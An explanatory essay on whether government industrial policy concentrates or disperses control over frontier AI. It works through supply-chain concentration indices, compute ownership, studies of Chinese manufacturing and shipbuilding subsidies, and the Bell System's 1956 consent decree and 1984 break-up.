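# Whether state industrial policy concentrates or disperses control over frontier AI

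## Industrial policy and control over frontier AI

Industrial policy is government action meant to build up chosen industries or firms. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1791 for protecting young American industries, and Britain, the United States, Germany and France all intervened in their economies as they grew rich. Economists still dispute when industrial policy works. Supporters say that markets leave some useful capacity unbuilt, while critics doubt that officials know enough to choose well and expect favoured firms to steer the process to their own benefit. Most of that dispute is about growth, but public support also changes who controls an industry.

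Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Control over it is the ability to decide who may build, use or stop such models, whether through ownership, supply, law or contract. Governments now pay for chip factories, buy computing time, take shares in companies and back national models. Whether this concentrates or disperses control depends largely on which part of the industry one examines and how one measures concentration.

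Industrial policy uses fairly few instruments. A grant is money that the firm keeps, such as the US government's awards to chip makers under the CHIPS Act of 2022. A loan must be repaid, sometimes only if the product sells, and European governments financed Airbus aircraft on such terms. Tax relief lowers the taxes of a firm that does what the government wants, as the US tax credit for investment in chip factories does. Governments can also buy a firm's products, as the American military did with integrated circuits when few others would. They can take an equity stake, a share in a company's ownership with or without votes, as the US government did with Intel in 2025. Protection keeps foreign rivals out. The economist Réka Juhász found that the parts of the French empire which Napoleon's blockade shielded most from British trade adopted mechanised cotton spinning faster than the rest. Finally,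 a government can build a facility and let others use it. In AI this usually means public compute, which is computing power that a government owns or pays for and allots to users it selects, such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

### The layers of AI supply

A frontier model developer is near the end of a long chain of suppliers, most of which it never deals with. Each step in the chain is a layer.

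The supply chain for frontier AI starts with chip-making machines. Printing the finest circuits on silicon requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which use light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI developers do not buy these scanners, but they need chips from the factories that do.

Several firms then share the work of making a chip. A designer such as Nvidia uses specialised software to design an accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI. A foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies, produces the processor. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working part. The developer needs accelerators in very large numbers, and a shortage at any one step delays the whole order.

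Data centres use accelerators to provide compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. They require buildings, cooling, networks and a great deal of electricity, and a developer can own this infrastructure or rent it from a cloud company. The developer then uses compute, data and skilled staff to train a model. Other companies build applications on the model, and revenue from those companies and their users pays for the next model.

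*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to inputs such as helium. It draws on an analysis of 117 policy documents from around the world. About a third of all references in those documents are to four elements, including public subsidy and state investment, while a third of the elements are never mentioned. Governments tend to focus on finished models and capital and overlook materials and packaging.

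### Counting the firms in a layer

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One takes each firm's market share in percent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered from 2,500 in 2023.

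Suppose three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, equivalent to about 2.6 equal firms. If the government subsidises the leader and the shares move to 60, 24 and 16, the index rises to 4,432, because the leader's gain adds 1,100 points and its rivals' losses subtract only 468. If the government had instead backed the smallest firm and the shares had moved to 45, 25 and 30, the index would have fallen to 3,550, even though the two subsidies could cost the same and add the same output.

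Even in this toy market, the index does not account for common ownership. If the government bought a controlling stake in all three firms, the score would stay at 3,800, although one owner could now direct all three.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to the whole AI chain, using figures as of July 2026. The table gives only the leading share for steps where the index could not be calculated from the data.

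| Step | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | – |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | 92% (in Taiwan) | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (the Taiwanese foundry TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
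| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |

Concentration is mild among well-known companies but severe among their suppliers. Further up the supply chain, a single country dominates production of several minerals. China, for example, produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives a concentration index by country of 9,804. Electricity has no score because the constraint is the queue for grid connections. A new generator in the United States typically waits about five years to connect, so a government can grant a valuable favour at little cost by giving it a place near the front.

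Akimitsu concludes from this pattern that export controls and industrial policy are the tools that remain for the most concentrated layers. A competition authority can block a merger between two cloud companies, but it cannot create a second maker of EUV scanners or inspect a foreign state's refineries. If this is right, industrial policy is close to the only tool for spreading control in those layers, so it matters a lot whether it does.

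Frontier model production is much more concentrated by country than by developer. Its concentration score is about 5,539 when models are grouped by the developers' nationality, up from 2,977 in 2023, but only about 490 when they are grouped by developer. Nearly all production is in the United States and China.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and many of its chip figures come from trade estimates. This hardly matters at the top of the table, where ASML has no rival under any method of counting. The low scores are less reliable. The figure for model usage comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, so it misses anyone who goes straight to OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, drew about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity that month. Yet according to *Geopolitics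 of AI*, a running collection from the research group Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free downloads explain some of that gap, but OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical.

The score of 490 has a different weakness, which is that its sample defines the frontier loosely, and a looser definition makes the field look more crowded. The sample includes 164 "frontier" models from 2025 alone, far more than anyone would list as the most capable. The figure of 5,539 is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040, which is lower than 5,539 but still more than twice the agencies' threshold.

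The cloud score of 1,410 is a minimum, because it seems to count only Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their shares of spending in the third quarter of 2025 at 29, 20 and 13 percent, and the squares of those numbers add up to exactly 1,410. If ten equal firms held the remaining 38 percent, the true score would be about 1,550, so the omission makes little difference here.

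### Who owns the compute

Cloud revenue is an indirect guide to AI, since much of it pays for ordinary storage and software. Epoch AI counts chips instead, and estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone had roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

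Those shares imply an HHI of at least about 1,150, the value if the other four companies split their 46 points evenly and everyone else's share is negligible. By the agencies' standard, that level of concentration is not necessarily alarming, though the trend is upward. The same data cast some doubt on the 86 percent share for a single accelerator maker. Google's holdings are equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and its own TPU chips supply almost 4 million of that, or around a fifth of the world's stock. The two figures are consistent only if the 86 percent excludes chips that companies design for themselves.

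Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, so it does not show how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because they rent nearly all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of use for December 2025, in H100-equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The ranges are wide, and OpenAI may well not be ahead of Google DeepMind. It is fairly clear, though, that two of the three largest users rent their compute, and that one of the main companies Anthropic rents from is Google, a direct competitor.

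The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of about 20 million. Most AI compute probably goes to other purposes, as Epoch AI also concludes. So a newcomer with enough money could in principle outbid other users for existing compute, without anyone building a chip factory first.

A country's share of AI compute can be measured by ownership or by location. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which may be a large omission. It puts the smuggled chips at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the median estimate would be about a third of all China's compute. By location, about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, regardless of who owns it. Those two shares give a country-level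 concentration index of nearly 5,300, close to the score for model production.

### Three questions to ask of a layer

A count of firms shows only how many hold the layer. Control also depends on who can enter next and who can direct or cut off the rest.

Control within a single layer can look dispersed by one measure and concentrated by another. Running frontier models looks like an open business, since OpenRouter lists a dozen providers and a new firm can enter by renting compute. But every provider depends on accelerators made using one company's packaging lines and another's lithography scanners. A firm in such a position can use its hold on a needed input or customer to keep rivals out of a market, which economists call foreclosure. A government with authority over that firm can do something similar through export licensing.

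In such a case, a refusal to sell is usually a greater danger than a price rise. Akimitsu uses a standard result to explain why the price matters little. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. For an input that makes up 1 percent of a chip's cost, a 10 percent price rise adds about 0.1 percent. If the supplier refuses to sell, the chip cannot be made at all. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The ban was a threat even though gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost.

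Some layers of the AI supply chain are more concentrated than others because they are harder to enter and their products are harder to replace. A well-funded company can train a competitive model within a few years on rented machines, but no company has yet matched ASML's most advanced lithography scanners. Support for one layer may therefore leave control over the whole chain unchanged. For example, if a government funds five new model developers, ASML is still the only source of those scanners.

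Concentration can also rise in the national market while it falls in the world market. For example, a foreign firm might have 80 percent of the world market and four home firms 5 percent each. The concentration index is then 6,500 for the world market and 2,500 among the home firms alone. If the government merges the four into a national champion, a firm it favours so that it can lead at home and compete abroad, the home index rises to 10,000 and the world index to 6,800. If the champion then grows to 40 percent of the world market at the foreign leader's expense, the world index falls to 5,200, well below where it began, and buyers everywhere have a real alternative. The home index stays at 10,000 because there is still only one home firm.

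"National" can refer to where a supplier has its headquarters or to where production takes place, and Liu and Turobov record the two separately. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of the 137 elements of the AI chain, but only one of the 137 is produced in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four are produced in Vietnam. A subsidy that brings a foreign company's factory into the country adds a place of production but no new owner. The host government may gain some hold over the plant through its laws and permits, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor a production site establishes government control by itself.

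### How support moves control

Larger firms tend to receive more subsidy. A tax credit of 25 percent pays $10 billion to a firm that invests $40 billion and $100 million to one that invests $400 million. That alone need not change their market shares, since both get back the same proportion. The scheme begins to favour the leader when it sets a minimum project size or requires matching funds, or when officials want quick results and choose the company that already has a site, engineers and customers. Officials also have reason to avoid an unknown newcomer, because a failed grant to one would embarrass them more than an unremarkable grant to the market leader.

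Learning by doing, the fall in unit cost as a producer's total past output grows, can make such an advantage last. Suppose every doubling of past output cuts unit cost by 20 percent. A firm that has made eight times as much as its rival is three doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of the rival's. A subsidy that raises the leader's output widens this gap, which remains after the subsidy ends. But the same mechanism can favour a newcomer, because temporary support may let it produce enough to lower its costs and survive without help. This is an old argument for protecting young industries, and Akimitsu applies it to mineral refining.

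A firm that has received public money also has the means and a motive to lobby for more, and for conditions that only a firm of its size can meet.

State support can also disperse control, most directly by lowering the cost of entry. In the 2000s China subsidised entry, investment and production in shipbuilding, and the entry rate rose by 200 percent. Many of the new firms were small and less productive, and the industry ended up with more capacity than it needed. Adding many weak firms may not limit the power of a strong one. It seems unlikely to do so in frontier AI, where competing seriously requires enormous amounts of compute.

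A second supplier may do more. Newcomers often stay out of a concentrated layer because the incumbent can cut its price until they fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared. Each decision made sense for the producer, but together they left nearly the whole market to China. Akimitsu proposes a guaranteed purchase or a price floor, so that a new refinery can get financing despite the threat of a price war. The index understates the benefit. Going from a single supplier to an 80/20 split lowers the score only from 10,000 to 6,800, still far above the agencies' threshold, but a customer whom the leader refuses can now buy from the smaller supplier, at least until its stock runs out.

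Shared access can let more developers use a technology without changing who owns it. Compulsory licensing, a legal duty to let others use one's patents, opens an incumbent's technology to entrants, and public compute lets universities and start-ups train models on machines they could not afford. The agency that allots the computing time gains power because it can turn applicants down. It also has to buy accelerators, so a public supercomputer that helps a dozen small developers may also bring a large order to the company that already has most of the accelerator market.

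## Chinese manufacturing subsidies, 1998–2007

Between 1998 and 2007, Chinese officials gave subsidies, tax relief and cheap credit to a large share of the country's manufacturers. In some cities, one firm in an industry got nearly all the support, while in others many firms shared it. Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Industrial Policy and Competition*, compared these cases and found that firms were more productive where support was spread more evenly. This is large-sample evidence for backing many firms instead of one, though it concerns productivity, not control.

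### Two firms and two sectors

The study starts from a model in which two strong firms can each work in sector A or sector B. Many small firms with higher costs also operate in both sectors. Customers spend the same amount in each sector, and an innovation cuts costs by more in A than in B. The example below uses invented numbers with Aghion and colleagues' formulas. In it, the strong firms' costs are 10 percent below the small firms', and an innovation cuts costs by 50 percent in A and 40 percent in B.

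Each strong firm has an even chance of getting an idea worth developing. A firm that gets one chooses how hard to work on it, and a probability of success q costs q²/2. The best q equals the profit that success would add.

If the two firms work in separate sectors, each can charge up to the small firms' costs and earn a profit of 10 percent of its sector's spending even without innovating. A successful innovation would add 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to profit in A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 in B. The firm in B can therefore expect a profit of 0.10 + ¼ × 0.36², or about 0.132.

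If both firms work in A, they undercut each other until the price equals their cost, and a firm that does not innovate earns nothing. A firm that innovates takes the whole sector and gains 0.5. Each firm's expected profit is ¼ × 0.5², or about 0.063, which is less than half of what the firm in B earns by staying there. So the firms stay in separate sectors, even though the chance of an innovation would be 50 percent if they competed, compared with an average of about 40 percent when they don't.

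A government can change this choice, for example by taxing all profits at 55 percent except those made in A. The firm in B then keeps 0.45 × 0.132, or 0.060, if it stays and 0.063 if it moves to A. It therefore moves, and both firms innovate harder to get ahead of each other.

Exempting only one firm does not have this effect. If the exempt firm is already in A, its rival stays in B because it would keep just 0.028 by moving to A. If the exempt firm is in B, it moves to A, but the other firm, still taxed, then does better by moving to B, so each is alone again. In the working-paper version of *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2012) therefore advise governments to target all the firms in a sector rather than just one.

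In the model, firms can also collude. If they expect to, they have less reason to avoid each other's sectors and less reason to innovate when they share one. The model therefore predicts that support does the most good in sectors where competition is intense.

### Measuring the spread of support

The data come from China's National Bureau of Statistics and include about 1.5 million observations of medium and large manufacturers, each covering one firm in one year. For the main tests, Aghion and colleagues kept the 1.07 million observations from firms with no foreign owners and at most a minority state holding, because state-owned and foreign firms behave quite differently.

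The study covers four kinds of support. The share of firms with a subsidy rose from 9 percent in 1998 to 15 percent in 2004, then fell to 12 percent. Between 42 and 50 percent of firms had tax holidays, defined as paying less than the statutory rate of income or value-added tax. The data do not record which loans the state directed, so the study infers cheap credit from low interest payments relative to a firm's current liabilities. Tariffs, the fourth kind, protect every firm in an industry alike, so officials cannot use them to favor some firms in that industry over others.

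Aghion and colleagues measure competition with the Lerner index, which they calculate as operating profit minus the cost of capital, divided by sales. The index is zero under perfect competition, because no firm earns more than its capital costs. They subtract it from 1, so a higher number means more competition. The average was 0.988, so firms in a typical sector earned only about 1.2 percent of sales above their capital costs.

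The study measures how widely subsidies are spread as 1 minus the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, using each firm's fractional share of subsidies, instead of sales, within its industry and city. A single recipient gives a score of 0, four equal recipients give 0.75 and ten give 0.9. The study leaves out each firm's own subsidy when calculating that firm's score, because a successful firm that attracted large subsidies could otherwise create a link between subsidies and productivity by itself.

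### How large the effects are

Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output a firm produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. The regressions compare each firm with itself in other years. The table shows approximately what percentage higher productivity was when support was more even.

| Kind of support | Average spread score | Gain from a score of 0 to a score of 1 | Gain from one standard deviation |
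|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | 0.57 | 3.1–4.1 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Tax holidays | 0.87 | 8.6–10.3 | 1.7–2.0 |
| Cheap loans | 0.85 | 5.7–8.5 | 1.2–1.7 |

The last column is the more realistic guide, since hardly any government could move from one extreme to the other. A gain of 1 or 2 percent would not change a firm's position much, because a firm one standard deviation above the sample average is nearly 60 percent more productive than the average firm. But the gain is about as large as the one associated with a firm's own subsidy or tax holiday.

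Subsidies seem to have had a larger effect when they went to young firms. When Aghion and colleagues gave the youngest firms the most weight in the spread score, the coefficient for subsidies tripled to 0.10. Giving more weight to large firms lowered it slightly. Weighting by age made little difference for tax holidays and loans.

The paper's other main claim, that support works better in sectors that are already competitive, has much weaker evidence. The coefficient is indistinguishable from zero for subsidies and negative for tariffs. The printed coefficient for tax holidays is also negative, although the text describes it as a gain. Whichever sign is correct, a one-standard-deviation change corresponds to an effect of only 0.3 percentage points.

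The result on spread also calls for caution. When a local industry booms, more firms may qualify for help and firms may also become more productive. The spread score tends to rise with the number of recipients, so industry growth could account for part of the effect even if officials were no more even-handed. Leaving out a firm's own subsidy does not solve this. Calculating productivity from revenue can also make higher prices look like greater efficiency. Aghion and colleagues checked this with firm-level prices for 1998 to 2003. The result for subsidies held under both of their productivity estimates, but the results for tax holidays and loans held under only one.

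### Later studies of Chinese support

Other researchers doubt that Chinese subsidies raised productivity. Howell (2017), in *Picking ‘winners’ in China*, found that they reduced firms' economic performance, even in higher-technology industries, where they did encourage innovation. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2007 to 2018, when their direct subsidies grew from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. The money tended to go to less productive companies, and slightly lower productivity followed. Even subsidies meant for research had no detectable benefit. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive, and it covers a later period and mostly mature companies. It did not test how evenly the money was spread, so it does not contradict the earlier finding on that question, but it suggests that spreading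 subsidies well cannot make up for targeting them badly.

Du, Girma and colleagues come closer to a direct test in *Who wins and who loses from state subsidies?* (2023), using similar data for the same decade. They compared local areas by the share of firms with subsidies. Recipients gained at every level, but private firms without a subsidy began to lose once more than about a quarter of the firms around them had one. Most areas were below that threshold, and the average share was around 15 percent. Where half the firms had subsidies, private recipients gained about 7 percent in productivity and other private firms lost about 12 percent, so private firms lost 2.5 percent on average. For state-owned and foreign firms, however, the overall effect was negative until nearly half of all firms had subsidies.

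This does not quite contradict Aghion and colleagues, because officials can divide money evenly among recipients and still leave out most of an industry. But it means a scheme covering half the firms may be worse than one covering very few.

Chinese shipbuilding is the main case against spreading support widely. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that the industry received about $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, more than two-thirds of it to help new firms enter. With this support 143 firms entered, compared with 64 in a simulation without it, an increase of about 120 percent (older estimates were 200 percent). The industry's domestic concentration index fell from 1,200 in 2004 to less than 500 in 2013. The policy increased the number of shipbuilders but was a poor investment, because the new firms were mostly inefficient and each yuan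 of support added only 0.18 yuan to firms' lifetime profits.

Barwick and colleagues then simulated support for only the 56 most profitable shipyards from 2014 on. This support returned 71 percent of its cost, compared with 37 percent when every shipyard received it. The result favors selective support, but for 56 firms rather than a single national champion. The case for selection also depends on officials being able to tell which firms are best. The government's actual list of 56 included only 31 of the shipyards selected in the simulation and was skewed towards state-owned companies.

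The two findings are more compatible than they first appear. Aghion and colleagues studied medium and large firms, and their model has two strong firms and a fringe of small ones that cannot innovate. They argue for spreading support among capable firms, whereas China's entry subsidies paid for shipyards that would not otherwise have existed. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) used language models to analyse 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They similarly found that, across the whole economy, industrial policies clearly raised firm entry but had only a weak and mixed link with productivity. Stanford FSI's summary of that work, *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China's Industrial Policy*, associates fiscal and land subsidies with entry, and research support and equity investment with productivity growth.

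Researchers disagree about which sectors to support. In *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that cheap credit between 2009 and 2020 went mainly to less competitive sectors with high markups. They estimate that ending this credit would have raised productivity losses in manufacturing from 2.9 to 5.5 percent. They reason that high returns are a sign of too little capital. The credit also kept weak firms in business.

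### Transfer to frontier AI

The model's starting assumption does not describe the leading AI developers well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already compete with one another, so no tax break is needed to bring them into the same sector. The model better fits a country whose best firms build applications or small specialised AI models because the frontier looks too crowded. A tax break open to all of these firms might draw several into frontier work. By the same logic, a contract for one firm would not bring in the others.

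The estimates are harder to apply to frontier AI than the model is, because they come from industries with many producers and almost no excess profit. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers, and some parts of their supply chain have far fewer firms. Only one company makes EUV scanners, for example, so a government cannot spread support among several producers.

Cost may be the most serious obstacle. If a government has $10 billion to give and each entrant needs $2 billion of help to train a competitive model, it can support five firms. Splitting the money equally among twenty firms would raise the spread score from 0.80 to 0.95, but each firm would get only $500 million, too little to train a competitive model. Firms that can raise the rest privately would need less help, but past some point a more even split would still produce fewer competitors.

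Aghion and colleagues recognise that China's home market was large enough for firms in most industries to reach an efficient size, and that smaller economies' markets may not be. For those economies, they suggest exposing the supported firms to foreign rivals, as South Korea did by making its firms compete in world markets. A country could back one or two AI developers this way and still keep them under commercial pressure. But that pressure acts on price and quality, and may do little to limit how a developer uses its most capable models.

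In the model, productivity can also rise while control becomes concentrated. When both firms are in sector A and one of them innovates, it takes every customer, and the sector's concentration index is 10,000. Competition still limits the winner's price to the old cost, because the other firm can still supply at that cost. The model assumes that the losing firm stays in business, but in frontier AI this limit depends on the losing developer keeping its staff and compute.

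A government that spreads subsidies across many firms still decides which firms receive them. Du and colleagues found that firms with a subsidy were nearly ten times as likely as other firms to have had one in the previous two years, and that political connections improved a firm's chances. Aghion and colleagues argue that firms lobby less for evenly spread support because each expects to profit less from it, but they did not test this. If a government funds ten AI developers instead of one through grants renewed every year, it has more independent firms to deal with, but it can also threaten to end the funding of all ten.

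## The Bell System and the 1956 consent decree

Instead of distributing money, a government can make a leading firm share its technology. The United States did this in 1956, when it made the Bell System, the country's telephone monopoly, license thousands of patents free of charge. Small firms in many industries built on those patents. The government had sued to open the telephone equipment market to competition, but Bell still dominated it in the 1970s.

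### A monopoly that bought from itself

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) began in 1885 as the long-distance arm of the Bell telephone company. By then, according to the Encyclopedia.com entry *American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, Bell firmly controlled the telephone business, including the main equipment supplier, Western Electric. Bell could take over a local telephone company's property if that company broke its contract.

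*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes AT&T by 1956 as the holding company for a group that covered every step of the telephone business. Bell Laboratories did the research, Western Electric made the equipment, and local operating companies provided telephone service. The group owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 percent of US telephone equipment.

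Regulators accepted the monopoly but limited the return Bell could earn on its investment. This gave Bell little reason to cut research, and in 1950 Bell Labs employed about 1 percent of American scientists and engineers. Its staff invented the transistor, the switch and amplifier on which modern electronics depend. More than half of Bell's patents were mainly useful outside telecommunications, partly because of its war work and partly because it paid for basic science.

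Bell owned much of the technology that a new equipment maker needed, and it also ran the companies that bought most of the equipment.

### The suit and the settlement

In January 1949 the US government sued Bell for monopolising telephone equipment. It wanted Western Electric separated from AT&T and split into three competing manufacturers. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents for reasonable fees.

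The Department of Defense opposed a break-up because it depended on Bell. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar, and Bell went on to run Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1952 the department helped Bell get the lawsuit frozen, arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, his attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". The secretary of defense wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Bell offered to license its patents, and the Justice Department eventually settled on roughly those terms. Investors seem to have thought the settlement was good for Bell. In early 1954, as it took shape, AT&T's shares gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies.

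The result was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept. From January 1956 Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents royalty-free and later ones at reasonable rates. The existing patents made up 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. Bell also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It kept Western Electric, and Bell's operating companies could still buy exclusively from it.

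A congressional subcommittee later called the decree "devoid of merit" and blamed it on the Defense Department's lobbying and the attorney general's lack of will to pursue Bell. Bell's defence contracts had the effect of protecting its monopoly, though that is not usually the purpose of such contracts. The government had come to rely on the company's research and so had a reason not to break it up.

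### What free licences changed

Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to test whether compulsory licensing leads to more innovation. An inventor who builds on a patent must cite it even when the licence is free, so citations roughly measure how much other firms built on Bell's work. The researchers matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit to other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often before 1949. The two groups gained citations at about the same rate until 1954. The Bell patents began gaining citations faster in 1955, when firms could already expect free licences.

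Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17 percent more than the roughly 11.5 times they would have without the decree. Citations from young, small firms and individual inventors rose by 32 percent and accounted for about 70 percent of the total gain. Citations from larger and older firms rose by about 6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small firms' citations probably rose more because Bell had preferred to swap patents before the decree, and small firms had few to offer.

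A few large companies, including General Electric and RCA, already had patent-sharing agreements with Bell and gained nothing from the decree. Their citations to Bell patents did not rise. This makes it less likely that Bell's fields simply became more popular in 1955.

These percentages come from the 2017 working paper, and the main estimate changed between drafts. An earlier version, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7 percent. The abstract of the journal version (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications and gives no percentage. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) repeated the published design without the transistor patents, and its figures again imply a rise of about 17 percent. The overall effect therefore looks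 fairly solid, but the split between small and large firms rests on the working paper.

Bell had already begun licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952, apparently in part to avoid provoking the government during the lawsuit. A licence came with training and cost $25,000 in advance, which counted towards later royalties. More than 30 companies bought one after a nine-day course, and several of the new chip firms started this way. Nagler and colleagues estimate that citations to the transistor patents rose by 135 percent. The working paper had found 52 percent with a broader set of patents, and it is hard to find a fair comparison for such an unusual invention. In both studies, citations did not rise further when royalties fell to zero in 1956. Being able to get a licence, and perhaps the training, seems to have mattered more than the price.

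### Why licences did little for telephone makers

Almost all the extra citations to Bell's patents came from outside telecommunications. Young and small firms made 1.1 more citations a year per 100 Bell patents in other fields and 0.3 more in telecommunications, where the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The telecommunications result is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Without the decree, these firms would have made only about 0.9 telecommunications citations a year, so a gain of 0.3 is an increase of about a third, similar to the increase in other fields. Telecommunications patent filings also rose somewhat. The data are too imprecise to show that licensing had no effect there.

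Bell's market share is better evidence. In the 1970s Western Electric still made 82 percent of US telephone equipment. The operating companies kept refusing to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so a rival with a free licence had few customers.

To illustrate this kind of foreclosure with invented numbers, suppose American telephone companies buy a million telephones a year at $20 each, and Bell's operating companies buy 850,000 of them. A new firm can make a telephone for $16 but must also spend $1.5 million a year on its factory and engineers. After paying Bell a royalty of $1 per telephone, it has $3 per telephone left to cover the $1.5 million.

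| Who will buy | Telephones sold | Earnings with royalty | Earnings with free licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies outside Bell | 150,000 | $450,000 | $600,000 |
| Bell's companies as well | 400,000 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |

In this example, neither the free licence nor open bidding is enough on its own to make the new firm profitable. If Bell's companies buy only from Western Electric, the firm cannot cover its fixed costs, even if it pays no royalty and wins every other customer. If Bell's companies take bids and the firm wins 400,000 orders, it makes a profit with the free licence and a loss without it.

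Bell's operating companies may have had a financial reason to turn down a cheaper telephone. Regulators limited what they could earn from local service, so much of the saving might have gone to their customers, while Western Electric's profit stayed in the group. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, consider this motive possible but debatable, since federal regulators were supposed to prevent such conduct.

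Licensees in other industries did not have this problem, because Bell did not control their customers and the decree barred it from competing with them. That ban may have encouraged some firms to build on Bell's patents, but it took effect together with the free licences, so the study cannot separate their effects.

### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, accusing Bell of refusing to connect rival equipment and long-distance carriers to its local networks and of steering its equipment purchases to Western Electric. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge, insisted on pursuing the case.

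AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. The regional companies had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. Most callers still depended on one local company, but that company no longer had an affiliated manufacturer to protect from competition.

Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. It was still dominant, since a 58 percent share alone adds 3,364 points to the concentration index. But the number of firms making telephone and telegraph equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

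Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in Bell's fields with patenting in similar fields where Bell had not been active. After the break-up was announced, patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent relative to the other fields (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 31 percent). Firms that had never patented before accounted for 37 percent of the increase, and firms already active in the same technology accounted for about half. Bell's successor companies filed about a quarter fewer patents than expected, but more highly cited ones.

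Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, attribute the industry's restructuring around the time of the break-up to both new technology and deregulation. They found that many firms entered and left, and that productivity grew faster after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to more productive plants. The two remedies came nearly three decades apart, so comparing their results is not a controlled test. Still, the large changes in telephone equipment came after the separation from Bell's operating companies, not after the free licences.

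Some of the new suppliers were foreign. An opening statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing called the restructuring "a trade disaster in the making" because it opened the American market without opening any other country's in return. Bell's habit of buying from itself had acted as a trade barrier. Removing that barrier gave American telephone companies more choice of suppliers but weakened the national champion at home.

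### Buyers in the AI supply chain

The Bell case supports a fairly narrow lesson for AI, which is that access to an input such as patents, computing time or a published model helps entrants only if they can also reach buyers. How much this lesson matters depends on the layer.

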